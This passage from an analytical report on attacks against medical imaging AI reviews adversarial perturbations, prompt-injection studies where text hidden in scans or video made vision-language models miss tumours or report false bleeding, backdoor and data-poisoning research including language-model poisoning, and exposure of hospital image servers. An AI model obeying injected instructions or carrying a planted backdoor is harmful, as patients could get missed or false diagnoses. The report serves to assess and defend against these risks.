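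It is unclear whether the Luxembourg results contradict those of Bortsova and colleagues on transfer, because Ghamizi and colleagues don't report scores for unaltered X-rays. The NIH model's score for the top finding was 13.8% when the attack used its own gradients and 15.7 to 15.8% when the attack came from one of the other five models. The scores could be this close because different training data gave the model almost no protection, or because the attacks did little and the models scored badly by this measure even on unaltered X-rays.

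Other results also suggest that the attacks were weaker than they could have been. The mixture model scored lower under transferred attacks (2.3 to 2.5%) than under an attack made with its own gradients (4.8%), although an attacker with the weights should be able to do at least as well as one without them. In another test, allowing larger changes to the pixels raised the score for the top finding from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger limit still permits every smaller change, so a thorough search should have found an attack at least as strong. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that their search was too short, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

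The Luxembourg work is mainly a lesson in how to test attacks. Its low scores show that the 100% success rates of the early studies don't apply to every chest X-ray model, but they don't measure how well attacks transfer.

### Attacks that keep the image realistic

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a different way to hide the change. Pal and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures, usually guided by a text description. They had the model reconstruct a real X-ray and adjusted the numerical form of the description until the reconstruction misled a classifier. The resulting changes tend to look like ordinary variation between X-rays, with less of the speckle that older attacks leave.

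The tests covered three research classifiers, first on one disease (atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung) and then on 15 labels at once. The older attacks in the table are three standard methods that change pixels directly.

| Task and classifier | Unaltered | Older attacks | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.56 |
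| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.53–0.66 | 0.40 |
| Many diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.49 |
| Many diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.45 |
| Many diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.44 |

The new attack had the largest effect in every row. Its lead was clearest for atelectasis, where the older attacks barely affected ResNet. With many diseases, the older attacks had already brought all three classifiers close to chance. Its altered images also stayed closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.91 compared with 0.85 for the best older method (1 means identical).

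Some of the damage may occur because passing an X-ray through an image generator can blur details that a classifier needs. Pal and colleagues report no comparison with X-rays that went through the generator without any attempt to mislead the classifier. Lost detail alone would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but not well below it, so the 0.39 and 0.40 for atelectasis are good evidence of a real attack. The 0.56 is harder to interpret.

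Pal and colleagues also checked whether a clinician still saw the same disease in the altered X-rays. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the test with many diseases. The first figure strongly supports the claim that only the software was fooled. The second supports it much less, since the reading changed for about one image in four. In those cases the generator may have altered the visible signs of disease, which would make the images closer to forged scans than to adversarial examples. A classifier that changes its answer may then be right. The paper doesn't give the number of images, and only one clinician seems to have assessed them, because Pal and colleagues list using several radiologists as a next step.

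The attack is also white-box, because it needs the classifier's gradients to adjust the description. Pal and colleagues leave transfer attacks and query-based attacks to future work. Their method makes the altered image more convincing but does not reduce the access an attacker needs.

A second group, Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), mostly failed to find realistic perturbations without using gradients. In *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, they used a search program to look for changes that misled a model while keeping the image's texture and structure almost the same. Under a strict limit, the perturbations consistently failed to shift the model's output by a meaningful amount. They suggest that realism inherently limits what an attacker can do.

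That goes further than the experiment supports. A search without gradients is weak, so its failure doesn't prove that there was no successful attack to find. The choice of measure also matters. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), which introduced the measure, lists sensitivity to adversarial attacks among its advantages, so a strict limit on FRD will exclude many adversarial perturbations almost by definition. An attacker has to stay within that limit only if somebody checks for it, and radiologists don't calculate radiomic distances when they look at images on a screen.

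The two results are compatible because the groups used different definitions of realism and gave the attacker different access. Together they suggest that gradients matter even more to an attacker who also wants the image to look natural. To confirm this, someone would need to run both kinds of search on the same models with the same measure.

### From research models to hospital products

All five teams that ran these attacks used research models, not products that a regulator had cleared for sale, so their figures don't establish how well an attack would transfer to such a product. A product's accuracy wouldn't show this either, because the collapsed-lung classifier that Finlayson and colleagues built was right on 94.9% of unaltered X-rays and on none after a white-box attack.

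These experiments mostly leave out one obstacle, preprocessing, which is everything the software does to an image before the network receives it. Bortsova and colleagues state that their attacker alters the exact input to the network, which for chest X-rays was a picture shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. An intruder in PACS would have to alter the much larger file that the hospital stores, and the product would then crop it, rescale it and adjust its brightness in ways the maker may never have published. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so a fine pattern added by the attacker can largely cancel out. An attacker who knew the exact procedure could allow for it, but that also requires inside knowledge.

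CT and MRI scans consist of many slices, and software may combine information from several of them, so a perturbation would have to work across slices. A larger scan also gives the attacker more pixels to change, but the average weight may shrink as the number of pixels grows, so the toy formula can't show whether larger scans are easier to attack overall. Early work in this area includes *No Evidence of Disease* (Irshad, Kim and Kim, 2026), which studies adversarial attacks on models that write reports from chest CT scans.

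An attacker with a poor substitute model could compensate by querying the real one to test and improve a perturbation. But outsiders often can't query it at all, and hospital staff can submit scans only slowly. At the Turkish hospital described earlier, the AI took a median of 4 minutes per X-ray, so 100 to 1,000 queries, one after another, would take between 7 and 67 hours and leave a record of many odd examinations. That product also withheld scores of 50 or below. An attacker trying to hide a disease could therefore watch the score fall towards the threshold, but one trying to make the AI report a false disease would see no score until the attack had worked.

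A manufacturer could measure most of this on its own product. It would have to give outside testers only the access a customer has, let them alter full-size files where a hospital stores them, and count how many scans they can get the product to label differently within a fixed number of queries.

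## Hidden text and poisoned training data

Prompt injection (hiding an instruction in a scan) and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) don't require calculated changes to the pixels. Attackers also don't need the model's weights, and not having them was the main obstacle to perturbation attacks. But prompt injection works only on software that takes written instructions, and data poisoning requires access to the training data before training ends.

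### Instructions hidden in a scan

Prompt injection works because a vision-language model cannot reliably tell its user's words from words in the material it reads. Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli told the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that "instructions and data blur together" (Behrends, *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*).

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) measured how often an added instruction makes a model miss a cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed, highly suspicious-looking tumours, three of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to overlook the tumour, either in the typed request, in the image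 itself or in another image sent just before.

| Model | Tumours missed, no injection | Tumours missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The increase was statistically significant for every model. Averaged over the models, it was 58 percentage points for CT, 61 for tissue slides and 32 for ultrasound. Even without an attack (middle column), these general-purpose models missed between one in six and two in five tumours that a specialist would find obvious, so a hospital already had good reason not to rely on them. The 594 attacks reused the same 18 pictures, so the effective sample is smaller than 594. Every picture showed a cancer, so the experiment could not test whether hidden text can make a model report one that isn't there.

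Instructions in faint or tiny text misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as those in large, clear text. Faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models, and Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of tumours with it, fewer than with no injection. The most likely explanation is that Claude 3 Opus couldn't read the words. If so, this protection could disappear as models get better at reading faint text.

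Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer for signs of tampering. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. The ethical instruction reduced its share of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%.

### Newer models and surgical video

Two members of that team took part in a follow-up, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 clips of surgical and endoscopic video instead of scans. The models had to do eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. The table gives the share of correct answers.

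| Model | No attack | False text in the request | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled less often than its predecessor and occasionally flagged that the text did not match the video. When the false text appeared only briefly, its accuracy stayed above 70%. This is progress for one company's models, but an assistant that is right half the time is of no use in an operating theatre.

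Zhang and colleagues also tested the opposite error. On ten clips without bleeding, text claiming that there was bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%, so injected text can make a model report a false finding as well as miss a real one. Disguising the text made it less effective against the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ten clips with bleeding, a conspicuous false message lowered Gemini's accuracy from 100% to 77%, while one made to look like device information lowered it only to 93%, a drop of less than one clip. Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently protect them, helping Qwen 2.5-VL but making o4-mini-high worse.

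The Claude, GPT and Gemini models in these two studies all have successors, and neither study shows how the successors would handle an altered scan.

### Demonstrations and incidents at the 2026 congress

Behrends reports that speakers in Vienna presented "real-world cases", and opens with two examples, an abdominal CT image containing a hidden instruction and a cyberattack on a health service. The CT image came from the experiment by Clusmann and colleagues, who ran all their attacks in a simulated setting. The cyberattack was a crime that began when someone in Ireland's health service clicked on a phishing email in 2021. The resulting ransomware shut down computer systems across the country, and recovery took months. The attackers locked files, but nothing in the account suggests that they altered a scan or misled an AI product.

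In the experiments, the attacks had some success against every model tested, but at very different rates, and Clusmann and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 1.5 because it refused to read radiology images. These results support a narrower claim than that of the session's chairman, Anton Becker, who said that all the exploits the speakers had described would work on any major commercial model.

### How a model learns a backdoor

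*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration of a backdoor. The researchers added mislabeled images of handwritten digits, each with a small bright mark in one corner, to a network's training set. The network's error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so testing it on those digits would not have revealed the backdoor. On marked digits, it gave the researchers' chosen wrong answer at least 99.9% of the time.

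The linear model from earlier shows why this works. Let $T$ be 1 if the trigger is present in a scan and 0 if it is absent, and let $w_T$ be the weight the model gives it. Let $y$ be the scan's label (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), $p$ the model's probability of disease, and $r$ the size of each training step. Standard training changes the weight after each scan by

$$\Delta w_T = r \times (y-p) \times T$$

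A poisoned scan shows disease and carries the trigger, but is labeled "no disease". At first the model predicts a high probability of disease, $p$, while the label $y$ is 0, so training lowers the trigger's weight. After enough such scans, the weight is negative enough to outweigh the visible signs of disease. A clean scan has no trigger ($T=0$), so it does not change the weight. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) use a similar linear model to work out which poisoned sentences would most affect a language model.

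The formula also suggests that the number of poisoned scans could matter more than their share, because even a million extra clean scans without the trigger don't push the weight back. But in real networks, the same weights respond to many features at once, so clean scans can interfere with the backdoor.

A trigger can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues trained a second network with a backdoor, this time on traffic signs. When they stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained another version of the network on Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A backdoor could also survive in a medical product built on someone else's network. However, the attacker in these experiments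 controlled the whole training process, and a hospital employee who contributes scans has far less influence.

### Where the figure of 100 to 500 comes from

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) claims that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, whatever the size of the training set. In its hypothetical opening scenario, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a set of a million (0.025%), and a radiology AI begins to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The paper reports no new attacks and takes its evidence from earlier experiments.

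The claim about dataset size rests mainly on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Abtahi also relies on work by Gu and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues, on *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), and on simulations of software agents that learn by trial and error.

| Experiment | What the model learned from | Amount of poison |
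|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Handwritten digits and traffic signs | 10% of the digits was enough |
| Wan and colleagues | General text, such as reviews | As few as 100 examples, about 2% of a set of roughly 5,000 |
| Rando and Tramèr | Text with human ratings | 100–250 samples, by Abtahi's account |
| Souly and colleagues | General text | 250 documents worked, 100 did not |
| Learning agents | Simulated environments | 150–300 samples, by Abtahi's account |

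None of these experiments used medical images. Abtahi's summary of the evidence on image networks mentions "some medical imaging datasets" without naming them, and an appendix lists further references, so the claim may have some support beyond these five sources.

The summary also seems to credit some results to the wrong papers. It cites Wan and colleagues for attacks with 250 to 500 samples on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Those numbers match Souly and colleagues, whereas Wan and colleagues used 20 to 400 samples and models of 0.77 to 11 billion parameters. A later journal version of *BadNets* is the source for the statement that image networks need about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether they learn from 10,000 images or a million. The 2017 version reports a percentage, and 10% of the 60,000 training images in its digit collection is about 6,000. Its traffic-sign collection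 has only 8,612 images.

The evidence from language models is much better. Souly and colleagues trained 72 of them from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more training text. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When they adapted an existing model using 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share.

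A rare mark on an X-ray resembles a rare phrase in a text, so the same thing could plausibly happen in an image model. These experiments don't show whether it would take 25 scans, 250 or 5,000. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data and whether a backdoor would survive the later training that commercial language models go through. In one of their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on how researchers set up the test, and that existing methods may not work in realistic conditions.

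A further problem with the lung cancer scenario is that its trigger, membership of a demographic group, also appears in clean scans. If the group accounts for a tenth of the million scans and 1% of its scans show early cancer, the training set has 1,000 correctly labelled examples of the cases the attacker wants the model to miss. If the attacker adds 250 more with the label "healthy", 80% of the group's 1,250 cancer scans still have the right label. A model that learned this proportion would give such a scan a probability of cancer of about 0.80, far above a threshold of 0.50. A larger dataset does dilute the poison when the trigger is this common. With ten million scans and the same 250 poisoned ones, 98% of the group's cancer scans would have the right label.

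*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, the 2025 preprint by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, gives much the same account with fewer qualifications. The journal version adds a confidence rating to each scenario and rates the radiology one "medium", meaning that the support comes from similar studies in related fields. It also says that the detection times, typically 6 to 12 months, are expert estimates. These ratings describe the evidence better than the abstract, which says that studies have demonstrated the attack on healthcare AI.

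The argument about size hardly matters for a model that learns from very few scans. Dikici and colleagues retrained brain-tumour software on at most 217 scans, so 100 poisoned scans would be a large share of its training data.

### What each route demands of an attacker

| | Perturbation | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The scan | The scan, or text that the model reads with it | The training data, and later a scan with the trigger |
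| Skill | Calculating a change that works on the target model | Writing an instruction that the model follows | Getting mislabelled scans through quality checks |
| Timing | Before the AI reads the scan | Before the AI reads the scan | Before training, followed by a wait for the new version |
| Choice of victim | Any patient whose scan the attacker can alter | Any patient whose scan or text the attacker can alter | Any patient whose scan carries the trigger |

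Prompt injection requires the least from an attacker. If the hospital uses a publicly available general-purpose model, the attacker can also test an instruction on the same model first, which is rarely possible with a specialised radiology product. But the tumour remains visible, so a radiologist who looks at the scan can still find it.

A backdoor takes much more patience. The attacker has to guess which scans the developer will use, and may wait months for a new version without knowing whether the poison worked. To target a particular patient, the attacker also has to get the trigger into that patient's scan. A naturally occurring trigger, such as a demographic trait, doesn't have to be inserted, but then the attacker can only target a group, and clean examples may cancel out the poison. Backdoors are attractive because one successful attack can affect every hospital that uses the model.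 A backdoor is also expensive to undo. Renato Cuocolo pointed out in Behrends's report that developers can't cut the bad data out of a finished model, so they have to retrain and revalidate it.

### Which products are exposed

Prompt injection can affect products that pass scans or records to a vision-language model, for example to draft a report, and any general-purpose assistant to which a doctor uploads a scan. There are probably few such products yet. In Applied Radiology's *Securing the Future* (2025), Akinci D'Antonoli said that the use of large language models in health care "is still in its early stages", though she expected it to expand rapidly. The experiments used general-purpose models, so they don't show which radiology products on sale would fail.

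Poisoning could in principle affect any product that learned from data. US regulators have cleared more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, according to Abtahi and colleagues, and most of them learned from data. A product's exposure depends on who can add to its training data. If the model stays fixed after sale, hospital staff can't poison it, and an attacker would have to corrupt the manufacturer's data or the pretrained network the model started from. The radiology scenario in the JMIR paper assumes a product that keeps retraining on images from the hospital's PACS. There, a technician with routine access could contribute poisoned scans without breaking into anything.

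## Can an attacker reach the images?

Perturbations and prompt injections only work if someone alters a scan, or its accompanying text, before the AI processes it. Criminals break into hospital networks so often that getting in can't be the main obstacle. Changing a particular patient's scan in time and without anyone noticing is much harder.

### Why image systems are exposed

DICOM dates from a time when hospital networks weren't connected to the internet. Huq and Alves explain in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* that it assumes the network around it can be trusted. Encryption has been available since 1999, but the standard doesn't require it. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) add in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that a server may ignore login details. Some servers check the name a connecting device gives, but any device can claim that name.

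Makers tend to ship their software with these protections turned off. Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two image viewers from five vendors, and none required a login or encrypted its traffic by default. Any program that connected could carry out every DICOM operation, including reading and storing images. But the researchers had turned off the test computer's firewall. In a hospital, someone would have to open the firewall, and sometimes change other settings, before a stranger could connect.

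Hospitals also buy from many suppliers. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), a report from a conference on imaging informatics, lists the points where data is passed on, from the doctor's order through the scanner, archive and workstation to the written report. It isn't always clear who is responsible for updating the software at each point. When Yaben and colleagues told vendors about exposed systems, most resisted or were sceptical, some blamed their customers, and one filed the warning as spam.

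### How many servers are open to the internet

In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet three times and found 3,979 DICOM servers that accepted a connection without a login, which is the latest reliable count. None used encryption, 1,782 ran outdated software, and 1,551 had a known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The scans had found 6,646 addresses that appeared to run DICOM, but 42 refused the connection and the team discarded 2,625 as false positives. Many of the false positives were probably decoys that security researchers run to watch attackers.

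Huq and Alves, who work for a security company, counted 3,627 servers in November and December 2025. The two totals are close, but the methods differ. About a third of the servers in the company's count did not identify their software, and Yaben and colleagues exclude such servers as decoys. The company also reports 321 copies of a 2009 version of an image viewer called OsiriX. Some of these may be decoys rather than neglected software, because Yaben and colleagues learned of 147 decoys imitating OsiriX. They concede that a real server might also fail to identify itself, so their own count may leave out some real servers.

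National figures vary for similar reasons. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 reachable systems in the UK, while Huq and Alves found 75. Rapid7 checked only the default connection point for DICOM, but Huq and Alves also checked several others.

The scan found 3,979 exposed image systems, but the true total is higher because the scan covered only five common connection points and no web portals. The number of exposed hospitals is far lower than 3,979. Yaben and colleagues could tie only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics. Address records are incomplete, so there are probably more, but nobody knows how many. Some of the other addresses may belong to research groups or vets.

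Yaben and colleagues doubt that the exposed servers mostly hold harmless test data, because an earlier scan by Yazdanmehr found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 servers. That is good evidence of a privacy problem, but it doesn't show that the servers hold images still waiting for a radiologist or an AI product. Altering an image that everyone has finished with would usually change nothing for the patient. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues ran only a harmless connection check and did not test whether a stranger could read or replace images.

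About half of the exposed services had disappeared by April, probably because their addresses had changed or they were temporary. Four of the five hospitals were unreachable by May. The researchers reported their findings to vendors and national response teams, but few owners seem to have fixed anything after a warning. Fewer than 5% of the changes the researchers saw between April and May made a service safer.

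### Getting in from inside the building

An attacker may be able to reach a hospital's images even if the hospital keeps its archive off the internet. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) describes three routes to the images: the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi and physical access to the equipment.

Yisroel Mirsky, one of the paper's four authors, led an authorised test of the physical route inside a hospital in 2019. According to Levy and colleagues, the testers easily got physical access to the image network and planted a device that gave them a way in. An intruder positioned between a scanner and the router could alter a scan before the router copies it, so comparing the radiologist's copy with the AI's would not reveal the change.

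The test shows that the physical route is realistic and that a hospital can't rely on its internet firewall alone. But it covered only one hospital, so we can't use it to estimate how many others would have let the testers in. Some hospitals may also have tightened their security since 2019.

### The record of intrusions

The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US healthcare in 2025, according to AHA (2026), the news service of the American Hospital Association. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare remains top cybercrime target* (2026) gives the same numbers and a total of 642. But TechTarget's *FBI IC3*, an article on the same FBI report, gives 278 ransomware attacks. That is exactly 460 minus 182, so someone may have confused the ransomware count with the total.

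AHA (2025) reported 238 ransomware attacks and 206 data breaches for 2024, so ransomware attacks nearly doubled in a year if 460 is right, but rose by only 17% if 278 is right. Two of the three outlets support the higher figure, and their total of 642 fits it, but this alone isn't enough to claim that attacks have doubled. On either figure, hundreds of intruders got far enough into US healthcare organisations for the victims to report it.

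In the European Union, healthcare providers had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024, more than any other essential sector. The figure comes from the European Commission's annual report, according to Healthcare in Europe, and Goodger and Kuiper of the European Policy Centre give the same one. Agence Europe's *EU wants to help healthcare sector combat cyber attacks on hospitals* gives a slightly higher figure, 309, for 2023. Over the same period, incidents in all sectors rose by 18% to 1,276, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025). That article refers to "cyber and operational threats", so some of the 1,276 may have been technical failures rather than attacks.

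None of these counts has a separate figure for radiology. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments. He also said that such attacks had "increased exponentially since 2000", but this is hard to establish without such data.

Decoy servers show some of what strangers do when they find an image archive. Yaben and colleagues ran two for 324 days, each with 50 fake patient records. The decoys logged 23,405 sessions, of which 4,998 remained after the researchers filtered out general internet noise. Visitors requested the entire patient list 15 times. Twelve of those requests came from an academic institution that says on its website that it only runs harmless scans. The other three came from two sources, and nobody went on to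 download an image.

That is very little interest in nearly a year. But the decoys were easy to recognise, so a capable intruder may have left right away. The decoys also imitated only part of DICOM and can't show how many visitors would have tried to change an image.

### What silent alteration needs

An intruder can read images, block access to them or change them without anyone noticing. Each has different requirements, so being able to do one doesn't mean an intruder can do the others, although news reports about exposed servers often imply that it does.

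| | Theft | Disruption | Silent alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to read images | Power to lock, delete or overload the system | Power to replace an image, or a position on its path |
| Which images | Any | As many as possible | Usually those of a chosen patient or group |
| Timing | Any time | Any time | Usually before the AI or the doctor reads the scan |
| If the hospital notices | The intruder may already have the data | The intruder wants the hospital to notice | The hospital can go back to the original or repeat the scan |

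Write access may not be much harder to get than read access. In the products that Yaben and colleagues installed, a stranger who could read images could also store them. The difficulties are in the other rows of the table.

The AI product at the hospital in Mardin returned its reading in a median of 4 minutes, so an intruder who wanted to mislead it would have had to find and alter the right X-ray within that time. Someone working by hand through a stolen account would usually be too late. An intruder already on the path between the scanner and the archive has time to prepare, but still has to know which patient to wait for.

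Once the router has sent the X-ray to several systems, an intruder who changes only one copy could be caught by anyone who compares it with the others. The altered image may also conflict with the patient's earlier scans or with one taken the next day. Finally, the change must either mislead a model that the intruder probably knows little about or deceive a radiologist.

The first term of the risk formula, the probability that somebody alters an image, is therefore a product too:

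$$P(\text{altered}) = P(\text{gets in}) \times P(\text{reaches images, if in}) \times P(\text{alters in time, if reached})$$

The FBI and EU counts provide some evidence on the first factor, and the server scans and Mirsky's test provide some on the second. There is no comparable evidence on the third, which also depends on whether an intruder wants to alter a scan when ransomware is an easier way to make money.

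Two kinds of attack avoid most of these demands. A blackmailer who wants to cast doubt on a whole archive, as in the scenario Renato Cuocolo described in Vienna, can alter any handful of scans at any time. And if a hospital's AI product retrains on images from PACS, an attacker can also target old scans, because they may end up in the training data. A badly protected archive therefore matters more for these two attacks than for an attack on one patient.

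### Do AI agents lower the skill required?

If AI agents can write and run the necessary programs, criminals who know nothing about machine learning could attempt attacks that used to need a specialist.

Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested part of this. Each AI agent received a trained medical prediction model, the patient data and written instructions, and had to program four security tests itself. One test made small deliberate changes to the inputs, as in a perturbation attack. Another was meant to identify which patients' records had been used to train the model. Each agent attempted six versions of the task, three times each.

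Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got full marks in all 18 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 11. Most of GPT-4o's failures happened because it ended the session before writing its results to a file. Apruzzese and colleagues had complained that researchers almost never count the cost of attacks. Claude's 18 runs cost about $12 in total, or 67 cents each, so this kind of programming now costs almost nothing.

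But Eniolade removed the obstacles that matter most in a hospital. The agents were given the model and its data, along with step-by-step instructions for each test. An agent got full marks if its results matched a reference solution, even if the model had resisted the attack. The models were also much simpler than those that read scans. Some used 30 measurements from breast tissue samples, and the others used eight items such as heart rate and age. Eniolade notes that the task would have to change to cover the deep networks common in radiology. However, the two OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents can probably do more than these results suggest.

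The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests a different skill, attacking simulated computer networks. Success in those tests is more relevant to breaking into a hospital's network, but it wouldn't show that an agent could find one patient's scan in an unfamiliar hospital within a few minutes, or that the staff wouldn't notice.

Agents are unlikely to make much difference to the easiest break-ins, because getting into a server without a login already takes little skill. They could help more with the tedious work after a break-in, such as finding which system passes images to the AI and preparing a change in time. This work is the hardest part of altering images unnoticed, and neither kind of test measures it.

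### Insiders, vendors and outsiders

An insider already has access that an outsider would have to gain. A technologist or PACS administrator has an account, knows how images move through the department, and may know which patients are scheduled and when. Some staff can also correct or replace images as part of their job. They usually lack knowledge of the AI model, so a perturbation would be as difficult for them as for anyone else. A forged scan or a line of hidden text would suit them better. Their main disadvantage is that the system may log what they do under their own name.

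A vendor that hosts an AI product has both the scans and the model, so an employee or anyone who breaks into its systems could be the well-informed attacker that white-box tests assume. A vendor's mistakes can also affect many hospitals at once. Huq and Alves found that 44% of the exposed servers fell into groups running identical software, so one flaw could let an attacker into hundreds of them. They also found that 1,119 of the servers, or 31%, were on rented cloud computers, where the customer is still responsible for setting the access rules correctly.

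The line between outsiders and insiders is not always clear. Reza Forghani, who oversees medical information for imaging at a large US hospital group, warned in Healthcare in Europe that stolen passwords combined with clever phishing can let attackers in. An outsider with a radiologist's password has the radiologist's access, though not their knowledge of the department. Forghani also warned that USB drives and the discs that carry scans between hospitals can bring in malicious software. A patient who hands over such a disc could also supply an altered scan of their own body without breaking into any system.

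The intrusion counts mostly record attacks by outsiders. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, says foreign ransomware gangs carry out the vast majority of attacks. The counts are a poor guide to how often insiders misuse their access, because an employee who had changed one scan would have every reason to keep quiet, unlike a gang, which must announce itself to demand a ransom.

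## Can forged or altered scans deceive radiologists?

Where a radiologist reads every scan, a perturbation that fools only the software may have no effect on the diagnosis. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) notes that a specialist may easily catch such an attack because the software's answer doesn't match the image. A forged scan gets around this check, so a radiologist who normally catches nine in ten of the AI's mistakes might catch almost none of those caused by forged scans.

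An attack meant only for software can also change what a clinician sees, as sometimes happened in the tests by Pal and colleagues. But most of the evidence on radiologists comes from scans forged to look convincingly diseased or healthy.

### Cancers added to CT scans and removed from them

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, forged scans with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a neural network that produces images with another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and this competition makes the fakes more convincing. The researchers trained one GAN to fill a small part of a CT scan with lung cancer and another to fill it with healthy tissue. The rest of the scan stayed the same, so the ribs, heart and airways were still the patient's own.

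Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that 60 were forged. The researchers also ran these scans through an AI model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. Afterwards, they told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them forged.

| | Added cancers diagnosed as real | Patients with removed cancers called healthy |
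|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, before the warning | 99% | 94% |
| Radiologists, after the warning | 60% | 87% |
| AI model | 100% | 87% or 100% |

The radiologists' percentages come from the paper's introduction. Mirsky and colleagues later give 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. The two sets of figures agree if the later one counts the AI as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. However, the detailed results show that the AI missed only 26 of the 30 removed cancers, and that the radiologists called the patient healthy in 90% of the readings rather than 94%. By any of these figures, nearly every forgery deceived radiologists who weren't expecting one.

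The radiologists read the scans carefully, spending about ten minutes on each. Before the warning, they were right in 29 of 30 readings of untouched scans with cancer and in all 30 readings of untouched scans without it. They thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up.

The warning helped mainly with added cancers, partly because one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. It hardly helped with removed ones. The warned radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 places where a cancer was missing, and suspected a removal in five places where nothing had changed. A removed tumour leaves only ordinary-looking lung, so even a suspicious reader has nothing to examine. The test with warned radiologists was small. Three people each read five scans with added cancers, so the 60% represents nine of 15 readings.

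Cruder forgeries were much less successful at fooling radiologists. Mirsky and colleagues pasted real tumours from other patients into ten scans, mixed these with ten real cancer scans and asked one of the radiologists to find the fakes. The radiologist caught all ten, but also called three of the real cancers fake. The researchers say their own method, by contrast, "succeeds nearly every time", but that result came from radiologists who had no reason to be suspicious. The fairer comparison is with the test in which radiologists were warned, where the better forgeries still fooled them more often than not.

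In 2019, a convincing forgery required a model built for the purpose. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors that follow written instructions can now add disease to real scans or remove it with high fidelity. Chen and colleagues assembled a collection of such edits covering 19 diseases to help develop detection software. Making a forgery therefore takes less expertise than it did in 2019, but an attacker must still get it into a hospital's archive.

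### Altered mammograms

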